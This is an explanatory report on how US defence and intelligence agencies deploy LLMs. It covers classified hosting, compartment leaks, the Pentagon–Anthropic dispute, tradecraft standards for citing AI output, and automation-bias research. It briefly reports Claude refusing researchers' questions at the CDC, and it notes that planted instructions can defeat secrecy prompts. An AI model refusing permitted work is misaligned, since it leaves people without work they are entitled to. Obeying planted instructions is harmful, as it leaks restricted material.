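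The installed system then needs an authority to operate, a signed decision by a senior official that the security risks are acceptable on a particular network. Engineers document the system's protections, testers try to break them, and the official weighs the weaknesses that remain. Stanley said the process can take up to 18 months and that the Pentagon is looking for ways to speed it up. The approval mainly concerns whether outsiders can break in or data can leak out, so it doesn't show that the model summarises reports correctly.

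An AI company needs clearance only once, but it releases new models every few months, so a model may be out of date before an official approves it. An agency can save time by approving the servers and the test procedure once, then admitting each new version that passes. Someone must still decide which changes are large enough to need a full review.

### Hosting and connection to data

Classified networks have no connection to the public internet, so analysts cannot use an AI company's website from them. Engineers instead copy the model onto servers inside the network. According to Semafor's *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift*, Claude reached these networks through Amazon's Top Secret cloud and Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform, which made it one of the few leading LLMs available for classified use.

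Isolating a classified network protects the agency's data, but it also stops the model's supplier from seeing misuse or faults. The Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's Claude for national security customers. Software on Claude Gov gives each prompt a risk score, but a California court found that Anthropic cannot read the scores and that the software cannot block an answer.

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's central portal for AI tools, opened in December 2025 for unclassified work. It started with Google's Gemini and has since added models from OpenAI and xAI. An agency can also give its staff a chatbot of its own, as the Defense Intelligence Agency has done with ChatDIA. Connecting either kind of chatbot to an agency's files makes it much more useful to analysts, but also creates a new way for secrets to leak.

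### How a search can cross compartments

Agencies place their most sensitive material in compartments, each open only to people who need it for their work, so a Top Secret clearance does not give access to every Top Secret file. Suppose the analyst in the launcher case is allowed to see the satellite images and the radio intercepts, but not the compartment that holds reports from the source in the defence ministry. The analyst asks a chatbot why the launchers left their garrison. If the search program behind the chatbot has access to everything, it finds the source's report, and the LLM writes that ministry officials describe the movement as an exercise.

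The analyst now knows that the agency has a source in the ministry, though nobody opened a forbidden document. The answer may carry no warning label because the LLM wrote new text instead of copying a marked page.

The main remedy is to make the search program use the permissions of the person asking, so that a restricted report never reaches the LLM. Telling the LLM to keep the report secret is much weaker, because a cleverly worded question or a planted instruction may get around it. Even a good filter leaves several gaps:

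- If engineers train a model on compartmented reports, traces of them may remain in its numerical settings, where no filter can separate one report from another. Training a separate model for every combination of permissions soon becomes impractical, since ten compartments allow 1,024 combinations (2¹⁰).
- Saved summaries, chat histories and an agent's notes can carry restricted material to a later user.
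- Several facts that a user may see can together reveal one that the user may not, and an LLM can combine them much faster than a person.
- A message that the user lacks access to three reports reveals that the reports exist.

Filtering also makes answers incomplete. Two analysts with different permissions can ask the same question and get different summaries, and neither will know what is missing. A statement such as "no reporting suggests an exercise" may be true only of the files the software searched, so the answer should list those files.

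The Marine Corps lets staff hold Maven Smart System (MSS) accounts only on networks they have permission to use, according to The Vanguard USA's *Marine Corps expands Maven Smart System to all echelons*, which relays reporting by DefenseScoop. This keeps people without a Top Secret clearance off the Top Secret version, but separating compartments within a network takes finer controls.

### One supplier, several, or a model the agency runs itself

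An agency can rely on one commercial supplier, use several, or run an open-weight model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numerical settings it acquires in training, so anyone with enough computing power can run it without the developer's help.

| | One commercial supplier | Several commercial suppliers | Open-weight model run by the agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | As good as that supplier's best model, with no alternative where it is weak | The agency can choose a model for each task | Usually behind the best commercial models, but staff can adapt it to secret data |
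| Control | One company sets the terms and decides how to train the model | Competition gives the agency more bargaining power | The agency keeps the weights, and nobody can switch them off |
| Cost | One approval and one installation | Repeated approvals and tests | Lower fees, but the agency pays for computing, engineers and security |
| Switching | Hard, because staff build their work around one model | Easier, if the software already runs with more than one | No supplier can force a change, but upgrades still need testing |

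Switching models is hard because staff tailor their instructions and software to the model they already use. They may have added an instruction to keep dates that the model would otherwise drop, or built software that expects its answers in a certain layout. A new model may behave differently, so engineers must rewrite the instructions, check every connected tool and [test the system again](#).

Palantir and the chip maker Nvidia offer agencies open-weight models. Nvidia's *Open Models, Closed Environments* says agencies can run customised versions of its Nemotron models on their own machines, train them on their own data and keep the weights. This is a sales claim. The package also runs on Palantir's software, so an agency could own its model and still depend on Palantir to manage access to data.

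Using several models does not remove that dependence either. The Marine Corps describes MSS as government-owned but contractor-operated, with data and interfaces that belong to the Pentagon, which should make it possible to leave Palantir. In practice, the Pentagon may have few older systems to return to. Stanley said that MSS had replaced "six, eight, ten" of them, according to Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*. An agency has good reason to keep a second model approved and connected for work that cannot stop, even if that model is weaker.

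### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

US agencies began using Claude in 2024, and the Pentagon had Claude Gov from March 2025. Anthropic's terms of use allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon granted Anthropic clearance and a $200 million agreement with both limits in place.

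The conflict began in autumn 2025, during talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026, as part of a new AI strategy, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

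That month US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Semafor reported that officials monitoring the raid had Claude on their screens. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, later alleged that Palantir had told the Pentagon that Anthropic was asking whether the mission had used its models. Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon and Anthropic disagree about what set off their rift.

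On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to the California court, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. But he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude or be declared a supply-chain risk, a label the government has traditionally reserved for foreign adversaries. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to make the company provide Claude without the limits.

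Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Agencies had six months to replace it. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even work unrelated to the military, and on 3 March he issued the formal designation.

### The case for each side

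The government mainly argues that the law and elected leaders should decide how the military fights, and that no company should have a veto over a lawful operation. Congress can ban a practice, courts can stop it and voters can remove the people who ordered it, but none of them chose the managers of an AI laboratory. A supplier's limits also need interpreting, and an officer in the middle of an operation cannot wait for the supplier's lawyers to decide whether a search of phone records counts as mass surveillance.

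Michael said the Pentagon was "scared" that Anthropic might cut off access at a critical moment, according to Business Insider's *Pentagon official details the 'holy cow' moments that sparked rift with Anthropic*. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration's position, Thayer (2026) makes a similar case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but argues that a supplier of essential AI creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses. WFMD reported that Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell also denied wanting the two prohibited uses. He said the Pentagon had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement.

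Anthropic accepts that the military, not a company, makes military decisions. It defends its limit on autonomous weapons on grounds of reliability, arguing that Claude makes mistakes, that Anthropic understands those mistakes better than its customers do, and that in this use a mistake could kill people. Amodei also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency might lawfully hold scattered records on millions of people, far more than its staff could ever read. An LLM could turn those records into a file on each person, and a promise to obey the law would then protect people less than it once did.

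The company also says its limits cover broad kinds of use, not individual operations. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Parnell's denial does not settle the matter, because a later official could change the policy without a change in the law. The contract would then be one of the few remaining barriers, and people can reasonably disagree about whether a private company should provide it. A sudden cut-off is less of a worry, because the California court found that Anthropic could not enforce its terms by technical means or access Claude after installation. Training is a more serious concern, since it can lead a model to refuse requests even on an isolated network. But the government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and an agency can check for refusals by testing a model on its own tasks before relying on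 it.

### Two designations and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two separate laws, so the company sued in two courts on 9 March. The California court temporarily blocked one designation later that month. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other, reasoning that financial harm to one company mattered less than keeping judges from managing the supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The two courts' final rulings also differed.

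| | California district court | Washington appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |
| Position in November 2026 | Permanent injunction against this designation | Designation in force, with a request for rehearing pending |

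In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no proper chance to respond first. The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it was meant to support. Lin noted that the Pentagon kept negotiating after the ban, telling Anthropic "we are very close here". She accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers, but objected to penalties that went much further.

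The Washington majority held that the statute before it does not require hostile intent. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, reports that the judges relied on evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would break its terms. They found it reasonable to fear that a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths. The refusals occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which the California court says was using the ordinary commercial Claude, not Claude Gov. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

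The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its advocacy, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does require malicious intent.

National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that, under this reading, the government might use the law against any domestic supplier whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. An agency with several suppliers would then worry less about any one company's terms, but the suppliers would have more reason to keep quiet about uses they consider unsafe.

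Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the request still pending, Morse predicted that the full court would take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

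### What replaced Claude in MSS

The Pentagon has not said publicly which models have replaced Claude in MSS. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said in a television interview on 11 October that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude with no effect on operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* reports that he named models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, and open-weight models such as Nemotron. His list covered the whole department, so it does not show which models run in MSS. Il Foglio's *Trump over dinner with Amodei* (2026) says that OpenAI replaced Anthropic in Maven, but gives no source.

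Sankar's claim of a smooth change is hard to check, and Palantir has an interest in making it because it sells the ability to switch models. The task had looked difficult in March, when Jeans and Stone reported for Reuters that MSS used many prompts and workflows built with Claude, citing two people familiar with the matter. Palantir had seven months to rebuild them, so both accounts may be right. Error rates from before and after the change would show whether analysts now get better or worse answers, but neither Palantir nor the Pentagon has published them.

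## Putting machine output into a written assessment

Once a model runs on a classified network, its output can end up in a report that a president or a commander reads. US agencies have detailed rules on how analysts write such reports, rules that officials drew up after two intelligence failures and before any agency used an LLM.

### The failures behind the rules

Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, several US agencies held information about the hijackers, but nobody combined it. The agencies made a different kind of mistake in October 2002, when their joint estimate stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Inspectors found no stockpiles after the invasion. The claim about mobile biological laboratories came largely from one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, whom the CIA could not interview until 2004. Analysts had also built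 new assessments on old ones and left out the doubts in the originals.

Harvard's Belfer Center (2024) links the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 to the findings of the commissions on September 11 and on weapons of mass destruction. The weapons commission reported in March 2005, after the law had passed, so Congress probably learned more about the Iraq estimate from the Senate inquiry of July 2004. The law's section on analytic integrity led to Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 203.

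An LLM can repeat the Iraq mistake within minutes. If it drops "possibly" from a summary and an analyst feeds that summary into the next request, the original doubt is lost.

### The nine tradecraft standards

ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the current text of ICD 203, adds nine tradecraft standards to the general qualities Congress asked for. The directive does not mention AI, so the table's last column is an inference from how detectors and LLMs work.

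| Standard | What a product must do | Strain from machine output |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sources | Describe the quality and credibility of sources, data and methods | High: an LLM may cite a report that does not exist or does not support the sentence |
| 2. Uncertainty | Give likelihood and confidence, and explain the doubts | High: a fluent sentence may have weak evidence behind it |
| 3. Reporting and judgement | Separate intelligence from assumptions and conclusions | High: an LLM can mix all three in one sentence |
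| 4. Alternatives | Assess other plausible explanations | Medium: an LLM lists them easily, but they may share one false assumption |
| 5. Relevance | Address what matters to the reader | Medium: the model has only the context that users and documents supply |
| 6. Argument | State a clear message and support it logically | Medium: good prose can hide a missing step |
| 7. Change | Explain how a judgement differs from earlier ones | High: a model update can change the answer without new evidence |
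| 8. Accuracy | Make the most accurate judgement possible, even a difficult one | Medium: depends on the task and the tests |
| 9. Visuals | Use images and charts where they help | Low for simple charts, higher for AI-made images |

The third standard is probably the hardest to meet. An analyst knows which sentences came from a report and which are the analyst's own conclusions. An LLM produces both in the same way, and nothing in the text marks the difference. If it writes, "The brigade is refuelling ahead of its annual exercise," the intercepted message it drew on may mention only fuel. The reference to the exercise may come from a press article or from a pattern in the training data.

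The seventh standard requires analysts to explain what new information or different reasoning led to a changed judgement. If a supplier updates its model and the next draft rates an attack as more likely, the analyst may have neither to offer. The agency could run the old and new versions on the same file to see whether the model caused the change, but only if it has kept the old version.

Under the eighth standard, the reader should receive the message the analyst intended to send. It is unclear how this rule applies to a product without a human author, so an agency that releases such a product should name an official responsible for its message.

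### Likelihood and confidence

ICD 203 gives analysts two sets of words for likelihood and ties both to the same percentages.

| Probability | First set of terms | Second set of terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | Almost no chance | Remote |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely | Highly improbable |
| 20–45% | Unlikely | Improbable |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | Likely | Probable |
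| 80–95% | Very likely | Highly probable |
| 95–99% | Almost certain | Nearly certain |

The directive strongly encourages analysts to stay within one set of terms, and a product that mixes the two sets must explain that the paired terms mean the same thing. Neighbouring ranges share an endpoint, so an analyst could describe 80% as either "likely" or "very likely".

Likelihood is how probable an event is, while confidence is how well the evidence supports that estimate. An analyst might put the chance of an exercise at 70% based on one untested source, then keep it at 70% after a month of good reporting, but with higher confidence. To stop readers from confusing the two, the directive forbids stating both in the same sentence, as in "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely."

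Machine output often blurs the distinction between likelihood and confidence. A detector's score of 0.9 for "launcher" does not mean a 90% chance that the object is a launcher, unless the detector has passed a calibration test. An LLM's statement "I am 90% confident of an attack" merges likelihood and confidence into one number. If calibration tests support a system's forecasts, an analyst can translate its 70% into "likely". The analyst still has to set the confidence level separately, because the LLM may lack information about a source's record or about reports that the search missed.

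### How to cite a machine

A companion directive from ODNI, ICD 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires a numbered endnote wherever the text cites a source directly or a specific part of the analysis depends on one. The endnote should point to the most original source available in a usable form. A source descriptor gives a single source's strengths and weaknesses, such as its access, age and possible bias. The directive also strongly encourages a summary statement on the evidence as a whole, including which sources really corroborate each other.

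The rule about original sources covers many uses of an LLM. When an LLM summarises an intercepted message, the endnote should cite the message itself, so the analyst has to open it. But some findings exist only in the software's output. If software compares 10,000 detections and reports that launchers move more often on Thursdays, the reader needs to know how it produced that result.

Intelligence Community Standard 206-01, which ODNI signed on 2 December 2024, sets rules for citing AI in assessments that use publicly or commercially available information. According to Federal News Network, these rules cover both classification models and generative systems, and the standard replaced a 2017 version that was not public. According to *Sourcing for OSINT*, a Pangea Research guide that quotes the standard, analysts must treat an AI tool as a source and cite it in enough detail for a reader to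 judge its contribution. The guide compares a model's training data to a human source's access, and its accuracy rate to that source's reliability.

A checklist in Zubic's *ICS 206–01* turns this into items for the analyst to record:

- the name of the tool or system
- its measured performance, such as precision and recall
- the origin of its training data
- the model version and relevant settings

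For generative AI, the prompt matters too. Babel Street's *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT*, a supplier's guide, reproduces a sample descriptor from the standard. The sample names an invented platform and gives the full prompt, which requests a formal report on Beijing and its history with citations from National Geographic. The descriptor shows readers what the analyst requested but not whether the magazine articles exist or support the text, so the analyst has to check both.

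These rules suit detectors better than LLMs. A detector has a precision and a recall for each class of object, while a free-text summary has no single equivalent. Suppliers of commercial LLMs rarely publish a full account of their training data, so the entry for its origin may contain little. The same prompt can produce different answers at different times, so the agency should save the output along with the prompt. ICD 206 already requires agencies to keep a record of changeable or short-lived sources for at least a year, and it lists a chat transcript as an example. The rule fits chatbots well, though its drafters in 2015 presumably had conversations between people in mind.

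Standard 206-01 leaves a larger gap in classified work. It covers open and commercial information, so it has no specific rules for an LLM summary of secret reports from human sources. The general requirements of ICD 206 still apply to the finished product, and agencies are supposed to ask for guidance when a new type of source does not fit the existing rules.

No public replacement for 206-01 had appeared by mid-2026. ODNI's online list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still included it in April 2026, alongside ICD 505 on artificial intelligence and a notice that the community's policies were under review. The Federation of American Scientists' list still showed the December 2024 version in July. Jason Barrett, the community's executive for open-source intelligence, had called that version "the first of several updates" in GovCIO Media & Research's *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source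 Intelligence*. Agencies may have internal or classified rules that go further.

### NGA's "machine-generated GEOINT" label

NGA, the imagery agency, puts a border around AI-generated products with the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence), which is harder to miss than a citation in an endnote. Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* reported in June 2025 that the label was already in use. Later accounts that date its start to June 2026 appear to be mistaken, unless they refer to a wider release. Whitworth, NGA's director at the time, suggested that no other US intelligence agency routinely used such a warning. He wanted commanders, the defence secretary and the president to know what they were looking at so that they could ask further questions.

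The label includes a matrix showing whether a machine handled the exploitation of the image, its dissemination, or both. Exploitation means extracting information from an image, such as identifying a launcher. Dissemination means sending the product to its readers. If only dissemination was automatic, an analyst identified the launcher and software sent out the result. If only exploitation was automatic, software identified the launcher, but a person handled the release and had a chance to stop an error. If both were automatic, a false detection could reach a commander before anyone at NGA had looked at it.

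An NGA spokesperson told Breaking Defense that software fills in the label from information attached to each product. This saves analysts time, but the label will be wrong if that information is wrong. NGA has not released an image of the template or the full text of the disclosures, so outsiders cannot tell whether readers receive an error rate. Without one, a commander knows that software found the launcher but not how often the software is right. Whitworth said that targeting, warning and safety of navigation may still need a human to double-check the model's output.

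### The CIA's first machine-written report

Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, announced the agency's first machine-written report in a speech on 9 April 2026. Government Executive reported only that the CIA had used AI to generate it, but Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) said nobody had been involved in writing it. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, citing Politico, called the report "fully autonomous".

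None of these accounts gives the report's subject, length, sources or readers, or the model that wrote it. They also don't specify whether a person reviewed the text before release, whether it carried a label or whether anyone later checked its accuracy. Even the word "report" is ambiguous, because intelligence officers use it for both raw information from a single source and finished analysis. The difference matters because putting an officer's notes into a standard format is much easier than judging whether a state will attack. NGA had been circulating machine-generated imagery products at least ten months earlier, although Semafor suggested that this may have been the first intelligence report of its kind.

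Semafor reported that the CIA plans to build its AI assistants, which Ellis calls "coworkers", into all its analytic platforms within two years. Ellis expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade, with AI as an "autonomous mission partner". The CIA has not said publicly which models the assistants will use, what tests they must pass or whether readers will learn that software drafted a judgement.

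The plan to have these assistants draft key judgements, the main conclusions of an assessment, is hard to reconcile with Ellis's assurance that they won't do analysts' thinking. An analyst who starts with a finished paragraph may improve its wording and never consider a different conclusion.

Checking drafts against the standards could be safer if the CIA limits the assistant to things it can verify. Software can find a judgement without an endnote, or a sentence that combines likelihood with confidence, but deciding whether an alternative explanation is plausible takes knowledge of the subject. Outsiders would also struggle to evaluate such a checker. Van Gelder (2019) noted in *The ODNI Rating Scale* that the document describing ODNI's scale for scoring products against ICD 203 did not appear to be publicly available. An agency should avoid using one model as both author and checker, because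 it may miss the same error twice.

### One judgement from draft to release

The launcher case, which is entirely invented, shows how an analyst could apply these rules. An LLM receives a satellite image report, two translated radio messages and an account from the source in the defence ministry. It writes: "Multiple sources confirm that all 12 launchers have left the garrison for an exercise. They will return within two weeks."

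The analyst first traces each claim to the material behind it.

| Claim in the draft | What the analyst finds | Text for release |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 launchers have left | The image shows nine empty garages and three with closed doors | Nine of 12 launcher garages are empty; the other three are closed |
| Multiple sources confirm an exercise | Only the ministry source mentions one, and he heard about it from a colleague | A source with indirect access reports an exercise |
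| The launchers will return within two weeks | No report gives a date, but last year's exercise lasted 12 days | If this exercise resembles last year's, the launchers should return within two weeks |

The radio messages mention only fuel deliveries, which would fit either an exercise or a deployment, so the analyst reports the messages without counting them as confirmation. The first two rows now contain reporting, and the third contains an assumption that the reader can see and reject.

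The analyst then writes the judgement without copying the draft: "The launchers have probably left for an exercise." Under ICD 203, "probably" means a chance of 55% to 80%. The analyst states the confidence level in a separate sentence: "We have low confidence in this judgement because it relies mainly on one source with indirect access, and we have not located the launchers since they left."

The analyst then sets out two alternatives. The state may be using an exercise as cover for a deployment to the border, or it may be scattering its launchers because it fears an attack. Warheads leaving storage would make the first more likely, and similar departures from other garrisons would point to the second. An LLM can help list such possibilities, but the analyst should check that collectors could detect each sign.

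During coordination, a military intelligence agency objects. Its analysts think there is a roughly even chance of a deployment, because the fuel deliveries are twice as large as last year's. The agencies discuss it and still disagree, so the product states the dissent and its reason. An LLM told to produce one agreed text might have merged the views into "some uncertainty remains", which would hide that one agency sees a much greater danger. The product also explains that last month's report found no unusual activity and that the new image changed the assessment.

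Finally, the analyst states in the assessment what the software did: "Software counted the empty garages, and an analyst checked the image. An LLM translated both radio messages, and a linguist checked them. An LLM wrote a first draft, but an analyst wrote the judgements." The agency keeps the prompts, outputs, model versions and list of searched files in its own records. An assessment produced this way counts as AI-assisted analysis.

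### Why two models are not two sources

Suppose the analyst puts the chance of a deployment at 20% when a new radio message arrives. One LLM interprets an obscure phrase in it as an order to load live warheads. A second LLM interprets the message the same way. The analyst is tempted to write that two systems independently point to a deployment.

Odds make the mistake easy to see. A 20% chance is the same as odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Assume that a finding like this is four times as likely to turn up if the state is deploying as if it is not. The analyst then multiplies the odds by 4:

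- After one finding, the odds are 0.25 × 4 = 1, which is a probability of 50%.
- After a second, independent finding of the same strength, the odds are 1 × 4 = 4, which is a probability of 4 ÷ 5, or 80%.
- If the second finding only repeats the first, it multiplies the odds by 1, and the probability stays at 50%.

On ICD 203's scale, the error moves a judgment from "roughly even chance" to the border between "likely" and "very likely". The error grows with more models. If five models read the same message and each reading is counted as separate evidence, the probability would appear to rise to 99.6%, above the top of the scale, although the agency still has only one message.

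If the main worry is that the first LLM misread the phrase, agreement from a model with different training makes a misreading less likely. The second finding might then multiply the odds by 1.5, raising the probability from 50% to 60%. But if the worry is that the enemy sent the message as a trick, agreement doesn't help, because both models would read the same false words. Agreement is also weaker evidence if the models share training data that leads them to the same mistake, or if one model's search results include the other's summary.

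A satellite image of warheads leaving a bunker could be a true second source, as could a well-placed person who had not heard about the message. Before counting two findings separately, the analyst should consider whether a single lie or error could have produced both. The source summary described in ICD 206 is a natural place to state the answer.

### Disclosure, audit and the cost in time

Debora Pfaff, a researcher at the National Intelligence University, argued in 2026 that existing tradecraft rules do not adequately address this kind of influence. She thinks generative AI affects analysis early, when an analyst frames a problem and chooses which explanations to consider. A label on the final wording would not reveal that influence. If an analyst's first question to an LLM was "Why is the state preparing an exercise?", the answer may have led the analyst to overlook the possibility of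 a deployment before writing anything.

Pfaff proposes that analysts separate AI contributions from human ones and describe the prompts they used. She wants agencies to keep audit logs, add validation steps and review cases in which AI-derived judgements led to mistakes. They would also protect dissent and structured methods for testing alternatives, train analysts in the limits of AI, and use several models alongside human judgement so that relying on one system does not lead everyone to the same answer. Using several models is sound if analysts use them to find different explanations, but not if they treat agreement between models as proof. Pfaff argues that these are good practices but does not report a trial of them.

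Labels would take time, which agencies say they lack. Speaking about adopting new technology in general, not about labels, CIA director John Ratcliffe said that "we have to move fast" and cannot wait for an approach without risk (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*). In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, warns that the intelligence community could become obsolete unless it changes its processes. Authentic8 (2026) complains that manual citation adds "friction to every report" and points to 11 formats under Standard 206-01. The company sells a tool that automates those citations, so it has an interest in stressing the burden, but the work is real.

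Long disclosures may also go unread. An analyst could easily send an LLM 60 prompts while preparing a three-page paper, and no minister will read them all. ICD 206 directs analysts to avoid exhaustive lists of sources. If nearly every product carries the same general statement that AI helped, readers may stop noticing it. A full prompt log can also contain compartmented information that many readers of the finished product are not allowed to see.

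These are good reasons to leave the log out of the report, but weaker reasons not to keep one. Software can record prompts and outputs while the analyst works. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* argues that AI tools could turn an analyst's steps, including discarded explanations, into a searchable record that others can audit. Reviewers could then check a random sample of products and every serious error. They would not need to read most of the logs, provided each was complete and only people with the right permissions could access it.

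ICD 206 already lets an agency release a product without full sourcing in a crisis, as long as it reissues the product with the missing information as soon as possible and within 30 days. An agency could treat the detailed AI record the same way and put only a short label on the first version. The label should not be left off, because a commander may act on the report long before the 30 days are over.

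It remains unclear whether labels improve decisions. NGA has not published evidence on how readers respond to its border. An agency could test this by giving two groups of officials the same reports, some with planted errors, and showing the label to only one group. If the labelled group caught no more errors than the other, a clearer label might help, but so might spending the same time checking the machine's work before release.

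## What human reviewers catch and miss

Agencies usually promise that a person will check a machine's output before anyone acts on it. The value of that check depends on how many errors the person catches and how many correct answers they wrongly change.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should lead a person to reject it. In what psychologists call an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong output, as when an analyst reports a fuel tanker as a launcher because a detector drew a box around it. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alert, as when an analyst misses a launcher in plain view because the detector didn't box it.

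In 2003 Patriot air-defence missiles shot down friendly aircraft in two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute the accidents partly to faults in the automated tracking and identification systems and partly to an established practice of using automated settings by default.

The opposite error, rejecting sound machine advice, is called algorithm aversion. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, give the example of the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

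A heavy workload encourages people to rely on the machine, because checking takes time. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people changed their answers to match the advice somewhat more often in harder rounds. Overload can also cause errors when no single piece of advice is wrong. *Generative AI for Analysts* (Xue, Zhang and Zhu, 2025) studied financial analysts after the data company FactSet launched an AI platform in 2023. The analysts used 40% more sources, yet their forecast errors rose by 59%, especially when they had a lot to keep track of.

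Reviewers can become less careful when a machine has a good record. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. If an agency installs a better model, its staff may therefore catch a smaller share of the remaining errors.

Fluent prose could have a similar effect, since readers often take good writing as a sign of careful work, but the evidence for this is mixed at best. *From Text to Trust* (2025) describes an experiment in which people used an AI's predictions about incomes and about whether offenders would reoffend. Adding an LLM-written analysis did not significantly change their accuracy or how much they relied on the AI, though those tasks are much simpler than reviewing an intelligence assessment.

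Researchers know less about how rank affects review. A junior analyst may hesitate to overturn a result that a general has already praised, and a senior officer may approve work without opening the sources. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023, but he measured what shaped their trust in AI, not whether they followed its bad advice. Kahn and colleagues recommend testing sergeants and mid-career officers. They also warn that standing orders requiring staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants will lead to errors even when the operators have no bias of their own.

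### Experiments with the public, cadets and soldiers

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 members of the public in 2022, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then received a second opinion from a supposed teammate, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

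Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. With AI advice, the estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI.

The experiment's measure counts a switch to a right answer the same as a switch to a wrong one, so a high switching rate doesn't prove automation bias. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in the practice rounds, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to want help. The "AI" was a scripted line of advice, so its age doesn't matter, but the experiment can't show how people respond to an LLM that gives reasons for its advice.

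Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Their comparison group was 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. When the AI gave wrong advice in the easier rounds, the cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the comparison group 18.2%, after adjustments for practice scores, AI knowledge and other differences. Cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answers when the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" as when it was still being tested. The comparison group was almost equally likely to change their answers in either case.

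The researchers think military training helped, but they say they cannot prove it. The two groups took the survey three years apart, and cadets are not yet officers. The study also tested only errors of commission, not whether people miss things the machine fails to flag.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which probably overstates their aversion to it. Each cadet completed five easy rounds, and about 44% of all rounds included AI advice, which gives roughly 519 easy rounds with advice. The paper's count of 516 trials is close to that, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI's advice matched the cadet's first answer. If so, a cadet who kept a correct answer that matched the AI's advice would count as having rejected it.

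In a larger military study, researchers built a replica of a real targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract quoted in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026). The main finding was that participants tended to distrust the system's recommendations, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Explaining the recommendations reduced this distrust and led to more thoughtful evaluation. Because no strike would follow, the participants may have behaved differently from a unit working through a long target list, such as the units in Gaza whose reported review times the next section examines.

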